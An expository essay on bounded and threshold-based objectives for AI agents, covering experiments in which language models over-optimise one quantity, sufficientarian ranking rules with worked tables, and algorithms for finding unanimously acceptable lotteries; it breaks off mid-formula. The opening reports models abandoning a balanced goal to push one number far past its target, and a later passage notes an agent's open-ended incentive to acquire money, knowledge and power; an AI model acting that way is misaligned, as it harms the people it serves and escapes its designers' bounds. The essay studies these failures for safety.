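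The models did much worse with two numbers, A and B, even though these were independent. They often did well at first, then began to push one number far above its target. In another test, they had to divide up to ten units per step between two running totals. Gains shrank as the totals grew, and the models were penalized for letting the totals drift apart. They often gave everything to one total. The table describes four of the failures.

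| Test and model | How it began | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two targets, GPT-4o mini | Both numbers close to target until step 41 | B is 227 above target |
| Two targets, GPT-4o mini | Large additions to B from step 8, growing steadily from step 31 | B is 10,978 above target |
| Two totals, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Totals almost equal at step 7, everything to A from step 11 | A is 1,076, B is 154 |
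| Two totals with a hint to balance them, GPT-4o mini | Equal shares at step 1, everything to B from step 6 | A is 125, B is 1,105 |

The rewards gave the models no reason to do this. In the second run, GPT-4o mini added 325 to B at step 99. This added 325 points to its reward, while the penalty for B's distance from its target was 109,840 points. In the third run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gained less than one point by giving its last ten units to A, and would have gained about six by giving them to B. The gap between the totals also reduced its reward by 460 points per step.

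In these cases, the models stopped following a sound objective rather than exploiting a badly written one. A comparable failure in an agent that looks after people would be to keep feeding one patient and forget the other. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that in some scenarios the numbers could describe another body, such as a human's.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose runs to illustrate the failures and didn't report how often each kind occurred. Some runs went well to the end. Both models are much weaker than current ones, and they had to answer with only numbers, with no reasoning in between. The experiment shows that understanding a bounded goal isn't enough to keep a model within its bounds, but the results may not hold for stronger models.

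The cause is also uncertain. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta suggest that models may fall back on maximising when a task confuses them, or may copy the pattern of their own earlier actions. Copying seems the better explanation for the run that ended at 10,978. From step 31, GPT-4o mini's additions to B went 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, which looks more like continuing a number series than maximising B. One could test this by hiding the earlier actions, which the models don't need for the task. If the additions still grew, copying could not be the reason.

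They also suggest that developers may be training models on a plain sum of several rewards, which lets a model make up for neglecting one goal by doing more of another. They would prefer training that applies a concave function to each reward before adding, so that each further gain on the same goal counts for less. This idea goes back to *soft maximin*, a 2021 proposal that approximates the rule of improving whatever is doing worst. Scores of 16 and 1 have a plain sum of 17, which beats the 12 from two scores of 6. Adding base-2 logarithms instead gives the uneven pair 4 and the even pair about 5.2. An agent trained this way would have a reason to attend to the lower score, but it would still be a maximiser, and with a logarithm more would always be worth something. Nobody has yet shown that such training would prevent the failures in BioBlue, where the rewards shown to the models already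 penalised imbalance heavily.

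## Choosing between people when not everyone can reach the threshold

A planner that knows its environment can work out in advance that two people can't both reach their thresholds. It then needs a rule for ranking the outcomes that leave somebody short. Four simple rules cover most of what philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed:

- *Plain total*: prefer the outcome in which people's scores add up to the most, $\sum_i s_i$.
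- *Headcount rule*: prefer the outcome in which more people reach the threshold.
- *Capped total*: prefer the outcome with the highest $\sum_i \min(s_i,t_i)$, so that points above a person's threshold count for nothing.
- *Maximin*: prefer the outcome in which the worst-off person has the highest score, $\min_i s_i$.

The plain total and maximin don't use the threshold. Every rule except the headcount rule needs scores that can be compared between people, so we assume for now that they can be.

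### Four plans for three people

An agent arranges care for three people, each with a threshold of 5, and has four plans to choose from.

| Plan | Scores | Plain total | People at 5 or more | Capped total | Total shortfall | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10, 4, 1 | 15 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| X | 5, 5, 0 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Y | 5, 4, 2 | 11 | 1 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Z | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

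Each rule selects a different plan. The plain total favours W, because the first person's five surplus points count as much as any others. The headcount rule favours X, the only plan that satisfies two people, although the third person gets nothing. The capped total favours Y. Maximin favours Z, which leaves everyone with at least 3 but satisfies nobody.

Maximising the capped total is the same as minimising the total shortfall. Each person's capped score is their threshold minus their shortfall, so adding up over everybody gives

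$$\sum_i \min(s_i,t_i)+\sum_i d_i=\sum_i t_i$$

No plan changes the right-hand side, so raising the capped total by a point lowers the total shortfall by a point. In the table, the two columns add up to 15 in every row. The proof assumes a fixed set of people. If a choice affects how many people will exist, designers also need something like a critical-level principle, which sets the score above which an extra life counts as an improvement.

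Under the capped total, a point counts the same for anyone below the threshold, whether they are one point short or five. Squaring the shortfalls before adding them makes a point count more for people who are further below. Reducing a shortfall from $d$ to $d-1$ lowers its square by $2d-1$, so a point lowers the sum by 7 if it goes to someone who is four short, but by only 1 if it goes to someone who is one short. The table gives $\sum_i d_i^{\,p}$, which the agent tries to minimize, for several values of $p$. With $p=0$, each person who falls short counts as 1.

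| Plan | $p=0$ | $p=1$ | $p=2$ | $p=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 5 | 17 | 65 |
| X | 1 | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| Y | 2 | 4 | 10 | 28 |
| Z | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |

An exponent of 0 gives the headcount rule, and an exponent of 1 gives the capped total. With squares, the agent still chooses Y, but Z moves from last place to second, and W and X are no longer tied. With cubes, the agent chooses Z, as it would under maximin. The higher the exponent, the more the largest shortfall dominates the sum. Once everybody reaches the threshold, the rule no longer resembles maximin, because all the shortfalls are zero, while an agent that follows maximin keeps trying to raise the lowest score.

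### What goes wrong with an average

Designers who know nothing about thresholds would probably maximise the total, or equivalently the average. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a logistics company that trains an agent to complete as many deliveries as possible. Deliveries go up, but service to some places gets much worse. The engineers increase the reward for delivering to those places, and the agent starts neglecting others. In the simplest version, with two customers, an agent that adds their scores with equal weights chooses scores of 10 and 0 over 4 each.

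A theorem published in October 2026 shows that an agent maximizing an average can also miss minimum standards it could have met. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study how to collect data for training a language model on many people's preferences. Asking people which of two answers they prefer is expensive, so developers ask about some pairs of answers and let an AI guess the rest. A person's "utility" here is how accurately the resulting data represent their preferences, not how satisfied they are, and a utility of 1 means perfect accuracy.

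The proof needs only two people and one question. Suppose the AI's guesses give Ann a utility of 0.1 and Ben a utility of 0.05, and whoever answers the question gets a utility of 1 instead.

| Who answers | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |

Let the minimum standard be 1 for Ann and 0.05 for Ben. Asking Ann meets both standards, but an agent that maximises the average asks Ben and leaves Ann at 0.1. The same happens whenever Ann starts at a level $\delta$ between 0 and 1 and Ben starts at $\delta/2$, so Ann can end up as close to zero as we like.

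This is a weaker argument for helping the worst off than it may seem. Ben's minimum is what he already has, and an agent following maximin would also ask Ben, because the lowest utility is then 0.1 instead of 0.05. The theorem shows that an average does not depend on the minimums people have set. The headcount rule and the capped total don't have this fault. If some outcome meets everyone's threshold, it has the highest possible headcount and no shortfall, so an agent following either rule will choose an outcome that does so.

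Ding and colleagues also prove that, with the right weights, maximizing the weighted average leads to the best way to meet the minimums. In the example, Ann needs a weight about 6% larger than Ben's. But their proof finds that best way first and then works out the weights from it, so designers would have to solve the problem before they could set the weights. The proof also assumes that each answer helps only one person, by a fixed amount. In other settings, suitable weights may not exist. Suppose Fan and colleagues' example had a third option that gives the customers 0 and 10, and each customer had a threshold of 4. Only the option of 4 each satisfies both, and its weighted average is 4 whatever the weights. But one customer must have at least half the weight, so the option that gives that customer 10 has a weighted average of at least 5. By changing the weights, the engineers can change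 which customer gets 0, but they can't make the option of 4 each score highest.

Both groups of researchers therefore also consider curved functions, under which a point counts for more when it goes to someone with a low score. With enough curvature, these functions lead to the same choice as maximin. Ding and colleagues tested a moderately curved function that also gave extra weight to a chosen group. Training with true answers for 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the average accuracy gap between a model trained only on guesses and one trained only on true answers.

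### Having enough

*Sufficientarianism* is the view that what matters morally is that each person has enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt set it out in 1987 as an alternative to equality. He held that a person has enough money if they are content, or could reasonably be content, with having no more. He thought that once everybody had enough, it would not matter morally whether some had more than others.

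Paula Casal later divided the view into a *positive thesis*, that it is valuable for people to reach the threshold, and a *negative thesis*, that no principle of distribution applies above it. Liam Shields proposed replacing the negative thesis with a *shift thesis*, the claim that our reasons for benefiting someone change abruptly when they have enough but don't have to disappear.

Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, offers a broader definition. Anyone who defends a threshold, Timmer argues, accepts three claims:

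- *Continuum claim*: having enough and not having enough are ranges on one scale, such as amounts of money.
- *Priority claim*: benefits in some ranges come before benefits in others, and not merely as a means to something else.
- *Deficiency claim*: the lower the range, the more priority it has.

The plain total and maximin fail this test because neither divides the scale into ranges. The headcount rule, the capped total and the sum of squared shortfalls can all pass. Instructing an agent to be sufficientarian would therefore not determine whether it should choose X or Y.

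Roger Crisp's *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003) puts the threshold at the point where an impartial spectator's compassion would run out. Benefits to people below it have absolute priority, so no benefit above it can outweigh them. Among people below it, a benefit matters more the larger it is, the more people receive it, and the worse off they are. This weighting is closer to adding up the squares of people's shortfalls than to counting how many people fall short.

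*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines a pass-or-fail criterion for sufficientarian fairness. A decision rule satisfies it if every relevant group's expected utility is above a given threshold. The criterion is easy to check, but it gives no guidance when no available decision rule passes.

### What the headcount rule commits an agent to

Economists often examine a rule by looking for a few simple principles, or *axioms*, that it alone satisfies. Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, do this for the headcount rule. Their scores run from 0, the worst life possible, to 1, the best. Let $a$ and $b$ be two outcomes, with $a_i$ for person $i$'s score in $a$. The expression $(x,a_{-i})$ means outcome $a$ with person $i$'s score changed to $x$, while $a \succsim b$ means that $a$ is at least as good as $b$, and $a \succ b$ that it is better. If $n(a,\alpha)$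 is the number of people who score at least $\alpha$ in outcome $a$, the headcount rule is

$$a \succsim b \iff n(a,\alpha)\ge n(b,\alpha)$$

The axioms are:

- *Monotonicity*: if nobody scores lower in $a$ than in $b$ and somebody scores higher, then $a\succsim b$.
- *Separability*: people who have the same score in both outcomes don't affect the ranking. If $a_i=b_i$ and $a\succsim b$, then $(x,a_{-i})\succsim(x,b_{-i})$ for every $x$.
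- *Prioritarian threshold*: there is a level $\beta$ between 0 and 1 such that $(\beta,\dots,\beta)\succ b$ whenever one person in $b$ scores less than $\beta$ and all the others have the same score, however high. It is never worth pushing one person below $\beta$ to lift everybody else above it.
- *Absolute individual improvement*: if $a\succ b$ and $a_i<1$, then $(1,a_{-i})\succsim(x,b_{-i})$ for every $x$. Giving someone the best possible life in the better outcome can't make it the worse one, whatever happens to that person in the other outcome.

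Alcantud and colleagues prove that a complete and consistent ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if it is the headcount rule for some threshold. A case with two people and a threshold of 0.5 shows how the proof works. Monotonicity and the prioritarian threshold imply that any outcome in which both people have at least 0.5 is better than any outcome in which one of them doesn't. Now compare $(0.4, 0.8)$ with $(0.9, 0.1)$, which satisfy one person each, and suppose that $(0.4, 0.8)$ were better. Absolute individual improvement, applied to the second person, would give

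$$(0.4,\,1)\succsim(0.9,\,0.5)$$

This is impossible, because both people in $(0.9, 0.5)$ have enough. Assuming instead that $(0.9, 0.1)$ is better leads to the same contradiction through the first person. The two outcomes must therefore be equally good, even though the unsatisfied person has 0.4 in one and 0.1 in the other.

Anyone who finds that result unacceptable has to reject an axiom, and absolute individual improvement is the obvious candidate. Suppose $(0.5, 0.1)$ is better than $(0.1, 0.4)$, as the headcount rule implies. The axiom then requires $(1, 0.1)$ to be at least as good as $(0.99, 0.4)$, even though moving from the latter to the former takes away three quarters of the second person's score and adds only 0.01 to the first person's. The capped total satisfies the other three axioms but not this one, because it ranks $(0.99, 0.4)$ higher, by 0.9 to 0.6. Alcantud and colleagues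 acknowledge that the axiom can have extremely unequal consequences. They don't recommend the headcount rule, and they point out that anyone who rejects one of its axioms must also reject the rule.

Their theorem also implies, more attractively, that the ranking ignores people's identities, although they never assume this. A second theorem replaces monotonicity and absolute individual improvement with *noninterference*. Suppose that $a$ is better than $b$, that one person's score then rises in both outcomes or falls in both, and that nobody else's changes. If that person now does better in $a$ than in $b$, the ranking must not switch to $b$. Alcantud and colleagues trace this idea to John Stuart Mill's principle that society should leave people alone in matters that affect nobody else. Under a rule with this property, an agent can't switch to an outcome that is worse for someone because of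 a misfortune that harmed only them.

Rules based on shortfalls have received less attention of this kind. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) distinguishes them from rules based on headcounts and identifies axioms for both.

### Leaving the worst off behind

Switching from plan Y to plan X raises the second person from 4 points to 5 and takes away both of the worst-off person's points. An agent that follows the headcount rule makes this switch and would refuse to reverse it, even though taking from a better-off person to help a worse-off one usually seems an improvement. Critics call this threshold fetishism. It is probably the most serious objection to the rule, and it is separate from the difficulty of computing which plan satisfies the most people.

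A defender of the headcount rule could point to goods that are useless in partial amounts. Suppose four patients each need four doses of a medicine for it to work at all, and there are only twelve doses. Curing three patients is clearly better than giving everyone three doses and curing nobody. Segall, in *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, mentions a similar case, in which army medics treat the soldiers they can quickly return to battle before those with the worst injuries. But the medicine case doesn't support the headcount rule over the capped total. If three doses do nothing, a patient who receives them gains no points, so the capped total also recommends curing three people. The rules disagree only when a partial benefit is worth something, and then it is hard to defend ignoring that benefit.

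Most sufficientarians now avoid the objection in a similar way. According to *Enough is too much* (Knight, 2021), they aim to give people enough "or as close to enough as is possible", so improvements that don't reach the threshold also count. An agent following this approach would measure how far people fall below the threshold instead of counting how many reach it.

Measuring shortfalls from the threshold doesn't settle when many small benefits outweigh one large one. In one of Crisp's cases, a person in a torture chamber has a score of 1, and several thousand people with migraines have 20, just below the threshold. The agent can either raise the tortured person to 20 or raise everyone with a migraine to 21. If the threshold is 22, helping the tortured person removes 19 points of shortfall and treating each migraine removes one, so an agent that follows the capped total treats the migraines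 if there are at least 20 of them. If the agent squares the shortfalls, it treats the migraines if there are at least 146, still far fewer than several thousand. Crisp replies that the compassion principle doesn't fix the weights, and that the size of the benefit could count enough to favor the tortured person. An agent following maximin would always help the tortured person.

Maximin has the opposite problem. Crisp imagines one person in serious pain, with a score of 8.9, and a thousand others in almost equally serious pain, with scores of 9.1. Maximin implies that giving the worst-off person a chocolate, which raises their score to 9, matters more than raising the thousand others to 100.

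### Inequality above the threshold

Casal describes a hospital that already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. A lavish donation then pays for delicious meals, films and rooms for visitors, and the administrators arbitrarily give all of this to a few patients. That seems unfair, but a view that includes the negative thesis provides no grounds for objecting. An agent that follows the headcount rule or the capped total would also be indifferent to how the donation was distributed.

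Crisp defends the indifference with a case about fine wine. Ten rich people have scores of 80 and 10,000 super-rich people have 90, and an agent can give two points' worth of wine to everyone in one group. Crisp finds it absurd to give the rich priority because they are worse off. Knight objects that the example is misleading because it makes us think of money and of a world that also contains poverty. In Knight's alternative, only two people exist, with scores of 999 and 1,000. Knight thinks there is slightly more reason to help the person at 999. The reason becomes stronger if the one-point difference is due to racial discrimination by someone who has since died.

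Timmer answers that this objection applies only to some forms of sufficientarianism. The three claims are compatible with an additional principle for people above the threshold. An agent could first minimise the total shortfall and then use a second criterion to choose among the plans that do equally well.

For an artificial agent, however, the choice of that criterion affects safety as well as fairness. If it is the plain total, the agent has an unlimited goal again as soon as everyone has enough. If it is equality, the agent may take things from people who are doing well. Crisp objects that egalitarians have a reason to prefer two groups at 9 each to one at 99 and another at 100, although everybody is far worse off with the first option. Maximin would avoid such levelling down, but it has no upper limit either. Indifference above the threshold makes the agent stop, even though it looks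 like a moral defect in the hospital case.

### Where to draw the line

Casal finds it strange that someone should go from absolute priority to none on reaching the threshold. Richard Arneson similarly objects that small differences in what matters shouldn't make large differences to what we ought to do. Which of the four plans is best can depend heavily on the threshold. The next table gives the best plan under each rule as the common threshold changes.

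| Threshold | Headcount rule | Capped total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Z | Z |
| 4 | W, X or Y | Y |
| 5 | X | Y |
| 6 | W | W or Y |
| 7 | W | W |

The headcount rule is more sensitive to the choice of threshold than the capped total is. At a threshold of 5, it ranks plan X alone in first place, but at 6, X satisfies nobody. Under the capped total, plan Y is best or tied for best at thresholds from 4 to 6. This gives a designer who isn't sure where to set the threshold a good reason to use the capped total.

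A suggestion in *Haves and Have-Nots* (2023), another study of the axioms behind sufficientarianism, makes this reason more precise. It mentions the possibility of a random threshold, with outcomes ranked by the expected number of people who reach it. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5. Someone with a score of 2 then has a 40% chance of having enough, and someone with 5 or more is certain to. The expected headcount is

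$$\sum_i \frac{\min(s_i,5)}{5}$$

which is just the capped total divided by 5. So an agent that wants as many people as possible to have enough, but is uncertain in this way about what enough is, should maximise the capped total. If the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 10, the same reasoning would lead to the plain total, because nobody in the four plans scores above 10. Too much uncertainty about the threshold removes its effect.

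Timmer offers several replies to the charge that thresholds are arbitrary. One is that day and night are different even though there is no exact moment at which day becomes night. Another is that some goals, such as freedom from deprivation, can be met completely. If two people are both entirely free from deprivation, it means little to call one freer from it than the other. Timmer also argues that sudden changes in priority aren't unique to thresholds, though this shows only that other theories share the problem. John Rawls, for example, put basic liberties before equal opportunity, so on his theory too a person can lose all priority once their liberties are secure.

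Timmer's most useful reply distinguishes natural thresholds from political ones. A natural threshold is a discoverable fact, such as the amount of money with which a person is actually content. A political threshold expresses what people owe each other. It may be somewhat arbitrary, but it can be legitimate if people set it by a fair democratic procedure and can challenge it afterwards. When it is unclear whether a person has enough, the default could be to treat them as if they don't. Political thresholds suit artificial agents well because they leave the choice of threshold to people. But the distinction doesn't tell those people where to begin, and *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* notes that the literature contains almost nothing on the subject.

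Segall's deeper objection is that no fundamental value could make a threshold matter. With a threshold of 20, sufficientarians prefer scores of 21 and 22 to scores of 19 and 25. Segall asks for whom this is better, since one person gains two points but the other loses three, leaving the group with fewer in total. Segall also considers various impersonal values, and concludes that sufficientarian claims about how good outcomes are have no foundation. The argument doesn't cover thresholds understood as duties of justice. It also seems less damaging to thresholds for artificial agents, because the main reason for those is practical. Designers want the agent to stop at some point, whether or not that point has special moral significance.

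### Is absolute priority excessive?

Knight accepts that a threshold may matter in itself and that sufficientarians can escape the objections about the worst off and about indifference. Knight's remaining objection is that they give such strong priority to reaching the threshold that the smallest improvement below it outweighs everything else. Knight presents four cases with a threshold of 100.

| What the case tests | Option A | Option B |
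|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefit | 200, 99 | 100, 100 |
| Number of people | Ten at 200, one at 99 | All eleven at 100 |
| Distribution above the threshold | 200, 200, 99 | 300, 100, 100 |
| Responsibility | Hard workers at 200, idlers at 99 | Hard workers at 100, idlers at 200 |

Knight thinks A is better in every case. The headcount rule, the capped total and maximin all favour B, because everyone has at least 100 in B, while A leaves a person or a group at 99. Even the plain total favours B in the last two cases, though only by a single point in the last case if the two groups are the same size. The threshold therefore doesn't account for everything wrong with B.

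Crisp has a partial defence, since the compassion principle gives absolute priority only to nontrivial benefits, and one point out of 100 may be trivial. Knight replies that the problem remains, because a tiny increase in the size of a benefit would still turn it from one that hardly matters into one that outweighs any benefit to people above the threshold. Crisp also accepts some extreme results. With a threshold of 25, the compassion principle favours raising one person from 22 to 24 over raising a whole group from 26 to 100.

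The best argument for absolute priority is that weaker kinds of priority can let trivial benefits to many people outweigh large benefits to a few who are badly off. In Crisp's example, ten people have a score of 1 and 15,000 have 98. An agent can raise the ten to 51 by relieving their pain, or raise the 15,000 to 99 by giving them each a chocolate. Crisp assigns a moral weight to each point, falling from 100 for the worst off to 1 for the best off. Relieving the pain is then worth 37,750 and giving the chocolates 45,000. Knight responds that people do accept such trade-offs. For example, shorter queues and nicer surroundings for ten million passengers a year can justify a new airport terminal, although building it will probably seriously injure a few workers.

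Knight therefore recommends *weighted sufficientarianism*, which gives extra but not absolute weight to people below the threshold. A simple version for an agent would count each point above the threshold at a fraction $\lambda$ of its normal value:

$$\sum_i \min(s_i,t)+\lambda\sum_i\max(s_i-t,\,0)$$

In the case about the size of the benefit, A is worth $199+100\lambda$ and B is worth 200, so the agent chooses A if $\lambda$ is above 0.01. In the case about numbers, a $\lambda$ of 0.001 is enough. But the formula doesn't help in the case about distribution above the threshold, because both options have 200 surplus points and B stays one point ahead whatever $\lambda$ is. Knight's own proposal handles this case by also giving weight to people who are worse off above the threshold, and it handles the last case by giving weight to responsibility.

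Another drawback of the formula for an artificial agent is that it has no maximum, however small $\lambda$ is. Designers could create a maximum by setting a second, higher threshold, above which extra points add no value. Timmer notes that some sufficientarians already use several thresholds on one scale. The values below are for a second threshold of 200 and a $\lambda$ of 0.02, and the last case has one hard worker and one idler.

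| Case | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefit | 201 | 200 |
| Number of people | 1,119 | 1,100 |
| Distribution above the threshold | 303 | 302 |
| Responsibility | 201 | 202 |

The agent now chooses A in the first three cases, and its objective has an upper limit. It still favours the idlers, but this fault may be worth accepting, because an agent that adjusted people's thresholds to what they deserved would have to monitor and judge how they live.

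The second threshold doesn't settle the dispute about numbers. In Crisp's chocolates case, with the lower threshold at 51 and the upper one at 100, relieving the pain removes 500 points of shortfall, while 15,000 chocolates are worth only 300 when $\lambda$ is 0.02. If more than 25,000 people would get a chocolate, the agent chooses the chocolates. A smaller $\lambda$ raises that cutoff, but at 0.01 or below the agent no longer chooses A in Knight's case about the size of the benefit.

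## Requiring that every person accept the outcome

An agent that follows the headcount rule or the capped total may leave one person far below their threshold for the sake of others. A stricter rule gives everyone a veto. An outcome, or a lottery over several outcomes, is *unanimously acceptable* if every person's expected score reaches that person's own threshold:

$$\mathbb{E}[s_i]\ge t_i \quad\text{for every person } i$$

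If every person must accept the outcome, one person's gain can't make up for another's shortfall, so the agent never has to compare scores between people. Dima and colleagues' planner could check this condition, but only if it had everybody's scores and thresholds. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) study an algorithm that is given neither. It proposes lotteries, and the people it asks can only accept or reject them. It either finds a lottery that everyone accepts or proves that none exists.

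Choo and colleagues have in mind decisions about releasing AI systems, where a safety team, a compliance team and the people affected may each have a minimum standard. If no single model meets every standard, a company might send 90% of requests to a capable but risky model and 10% to a more robust one.

### Why mixing options can help

In Choo and colleagues' first example, there are two people and two options. The first person gives option 1 a score of 1 and option 2 a score of 0, while the second person does the reverse. Both have a threshold of 0.6, so each needs their favourite to have a probability of at least 0.6. The probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so no lottery satisfies both people. If both thresholds were 0.5, a fair coin would.

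The second example has three people and three options.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Person 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Person 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Person 2 rejects option 1, person 3 rejects option 2, and person 1 rejects option 3, so there is no option that everyone accepts. But all three people accept a lottery that picks options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. Their expected scores under the lottery are 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32.

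To see why, picture every lottery as a point in a triangle with the three options at its corners. The closer a point is to a corner, the more likely that option is. A person's expected score changes at a constant rate as you move across the triangle in a straight line, so the lotteries they accept all lie on one side of a line. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the probabilities of the options, the conditions for acceptance simplify to:

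- Person 1: $x_1\ge x_3$
- Person 2: $0.8x_1+0.5x_3\le 0.3$
- Person 3: $x_3\ge 0.125$

No corner of the triangle meets all three conditions, but a small region inside the triangle does, covering just under 2% of the total area. An agent that could only choose single options could not reach this region. Mixing two options isn't enough either, because person 3 requires some chance of option 3, person 1 then requires at least as much chance of option 1, and person 2 won't accept a mixture of only those two.

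These are expected scores, however, and whichever option the agent finally draws, somebody ends up below their threshold.

### Finding the lottery by asking

To locate one person's line, the algorithm first checks whether they accept each option on its own. It then mixes an option they reject with one they accept, and repeatedly halves the range of mixtures to narrow down where their answer changes. If scores and thresholds come in steps of 0.1, each search takes eight questions. With three options, two searches are enough to locate the line, so the algorithm needs 19 questions per person. With steps of 0.01, each search would take 15 questions.

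The algorithm doesn't have to learn everyone's line. It proposes a lottery that fits the lines it already knows and asks the remaining people whether they accept it. If someone rejects it, the algorithm learns that person's line and proposes a new lottery. In the three-person example, it starts with option 1, which person 2 rejects. After learning person 2's line, it proposes option 1 with probability 0.375 and option 2 with probability 0.625, which person 3 rejects. After learning person 3's line, it proposes probabilities of roughly 0.30, 0.58 and 0.12, and person 1 accepts. This takes 43 questions, compared with 57 to learn all three lines.

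The final lottery gives persons 2 and 3 exactly their thresholds, while person 1 gets 0.67, which is above the threshold of 0.6. Person 1 gets this surplus because the algorithm picks the acceptable lottery in which option 1 is most likely. If the designers had listed option 3 first, person 3 would have got the surplus. The order of the list determines who does better than the minimum here, though the designers may think of it as a technical detail.

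In the worst case, the number of questions grows with the square of the number of people. Choo and colleagues therefore also offer a randomised version for large groups. It learns the lines of a random sample of people, finds a lottery they would all accept, and asks everyone whether they accept it. Anyone who rejects it becomes twice as likely to be in the next sample. With three options and a million people, the constants in the proof imply that the algorithm learns at most about 6,000 people's lines on average. But everyone still has to respond to up to about 95 proposals, which seems realistic only if software answers for them.

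Any method must ask everybody at least once when an acceptable lottery exists, because a person it skipped might reject everything. The assumption that scores come in steps is also necessary. Suppose one person needs option 1 to have a probability of at least $t$, and another needs option 2 to have a probability of at least $1-t$. Only giving option 1 a probability of exactly $t$ satisfies both, and if $t$ can be any number, no finite series of yes-or-no answers will always find it. But rounding to steps of size $\varepsilon$ means that a lottery that passes can leave someone up to $2\varepsilon$ below their true threshold. With steps of 0.1, the shortfall can reach 0.2, which is two thirds of person 3's threshold.

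### Counting acceptances instead

An agent that can't satisfy everyone might follow the headcount rule and look for the lottery that the most people accept. Choo and colleagues prove that finding this lottery is NP-hard, even if the agent knows every score and threshold and all the scores are 0 or 1. An efficient method for solving every case of an NP-hard problem would also solve a vast class of other problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Checking whether some lottery satisfies everyone is far easier. If the agent knows the scores and thresholds, this is a linear program, which computers solve routinely.

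The proof turns another hard problem into a vote. The problem is to decide whether a social network contains $k$ people who all know each other. Create one option for each member of the network, then add three kinds of voter:

- Some voters reject any lottery that gives a particular option a probability above $1/k$. There are so many of them that upsetting them never pays.
- One voter for each option accepts only if that option has a probability of at least $1/k$.
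- One voter for each pair of acquaintances accepts only if the pair's two options have a combined probability of at least $2/k$.

To win the most votes, the agent has to spread the probability evenly over $k$ members of the network, and it gains an extra vote for each pair of them who know each other. It can get the highest conceivable total only if the network contains $k$ people who all know each other. Anyone who could always find the most widely accepted lottery could therefore solve the network problem too.

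Computing time is an objection to the headcount rule only when there are many options. With three options, one of the best lotteries always lies where two lines cross, counting the edges of the triangle as lines. A thousand people produce at most about half a million crossings, and a computer can check them all.

### When nothing is acceptable to everyone

When no acceptable lottery exists, the algorithm can also identify a group of people, no larger than the number of options, whose demands can't all be met. With two options, the group is either one person who rejects both or two people who can't agree. With three options, it may need to include three people. If each of them needs a different option to have a probability of 0.4, any two can agree but all three can't. Identifying the group helps designers find the problem, but it also exposes those people to pressure from everyone else. Other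 groups may be in conflict too, so winning over the people identified might not end the deadlock.

The agent could respond by doing nothing. This favours anyone who is content with how things are, and gives them little reason to accept a change that would make them even slightly worse off. It harms people who need something to change, such as a patient whose condition worsens while the agent waits.

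Choo and colleagues recommend changing the options instead, for example by adding safeguards to an AI system. In their two-person example, suppose engineers develop a third option that the first person scores at 0.8 and the second at 0.5. The second person still rejects this option if the agent is certain to choose it. But if the agent chooses it with probability 0.78 and option 2 with probability 0.22, the expected scores are about 0.62 and 0.61, and both people accept.

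Searching for a new option that everyone accepts is probably the best response when there is time. But the search favours people who are happy to wait, and whoever designs the new options influences who gains from them. An agent ordered to keep searching until everybody agrees also poses a safety problem, because more money, knowledge and power would usually give it more options, so it has an open-ended reason to acquire all three.

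The agent could also lower a threshold. Reducing one person's threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 would end the deadlock, with that person making the whole concession. Reducing both thresholds to 0.5 looks fairer, but a reduction of 0.1 may matter much more to one person than to the other. The agent still has to compare people to judge what concession is fair.

Finally, designers could drop the requirement that everyone accept the outcome. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) acknowledges that this may be necessary when unanimity is impractical or impossible, but argues that nobody should then call the result consent, because the procedure binds some people without their authorisation.

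How much protection they lose depends on the new rule. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), the AI researcher Thomas Cederborg imagines a 51% majority who agree about everything and would quite like to see the other 49% hurt as much as possible. An AI that always follows the majority would do this, however weak the majority's preference. Another rule lets a randomly chosen person decide whenever negotiations fail. Cederborg argues that this rewards malice, even though it might seem to protect minorities, because people will concede more to someone who would use that power to do them terrible harm.

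In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study rules for deciding which options should have society's consent. To protect minorities, they adapt an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin that lets a group block a share of the options roughly in proportion to its size. Cederborg's 49% could then block almost half the options. A single objector among a hundred people couldn't block any of ten options. This prevents one person from holding up everyone else, but leaves that person unprotected if only they are harmed.

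### Vetoes and exaggerated demands

Choo and colleagues deliberately assume that people answer honestly. This is a serious limitation because their algorithm gives people a reason to lie. In the three-person example, person 2 has a threshold of 0.7 and gets exactly 0.7. If person 2 pretends the threshold is 0.8 by rejecting everything worth less, the algorithm finds a lottery that gives them 0.8, and person 1's score falls from 0.67 to 0.62. If person 2 pretends it is 0.9, no acceptable lottery exists.

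Each person is therefore tempted to ask for more without knowing how much the others can give up. Person 3 could claim to need 0.35 instead of 0.3 and get it if the others were honest. But if person 2 also exaggerates and claims 0.8, the two demands cause a deadlock. Because everyone has a veto, the whole group then loses the agreement, including anyone who was honest.

People may also veto a proposal because blocking it benefits them. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) analyses $N$ parties who each gain $b$ if a proposal passes, but can secure a smaller private gain $s$ by vetoing it. If a party believes that each of the others will independently refrain from a veto with probability $q$, it does best to refrain as well only when

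$$b\,q^{N-1}\ge s$$

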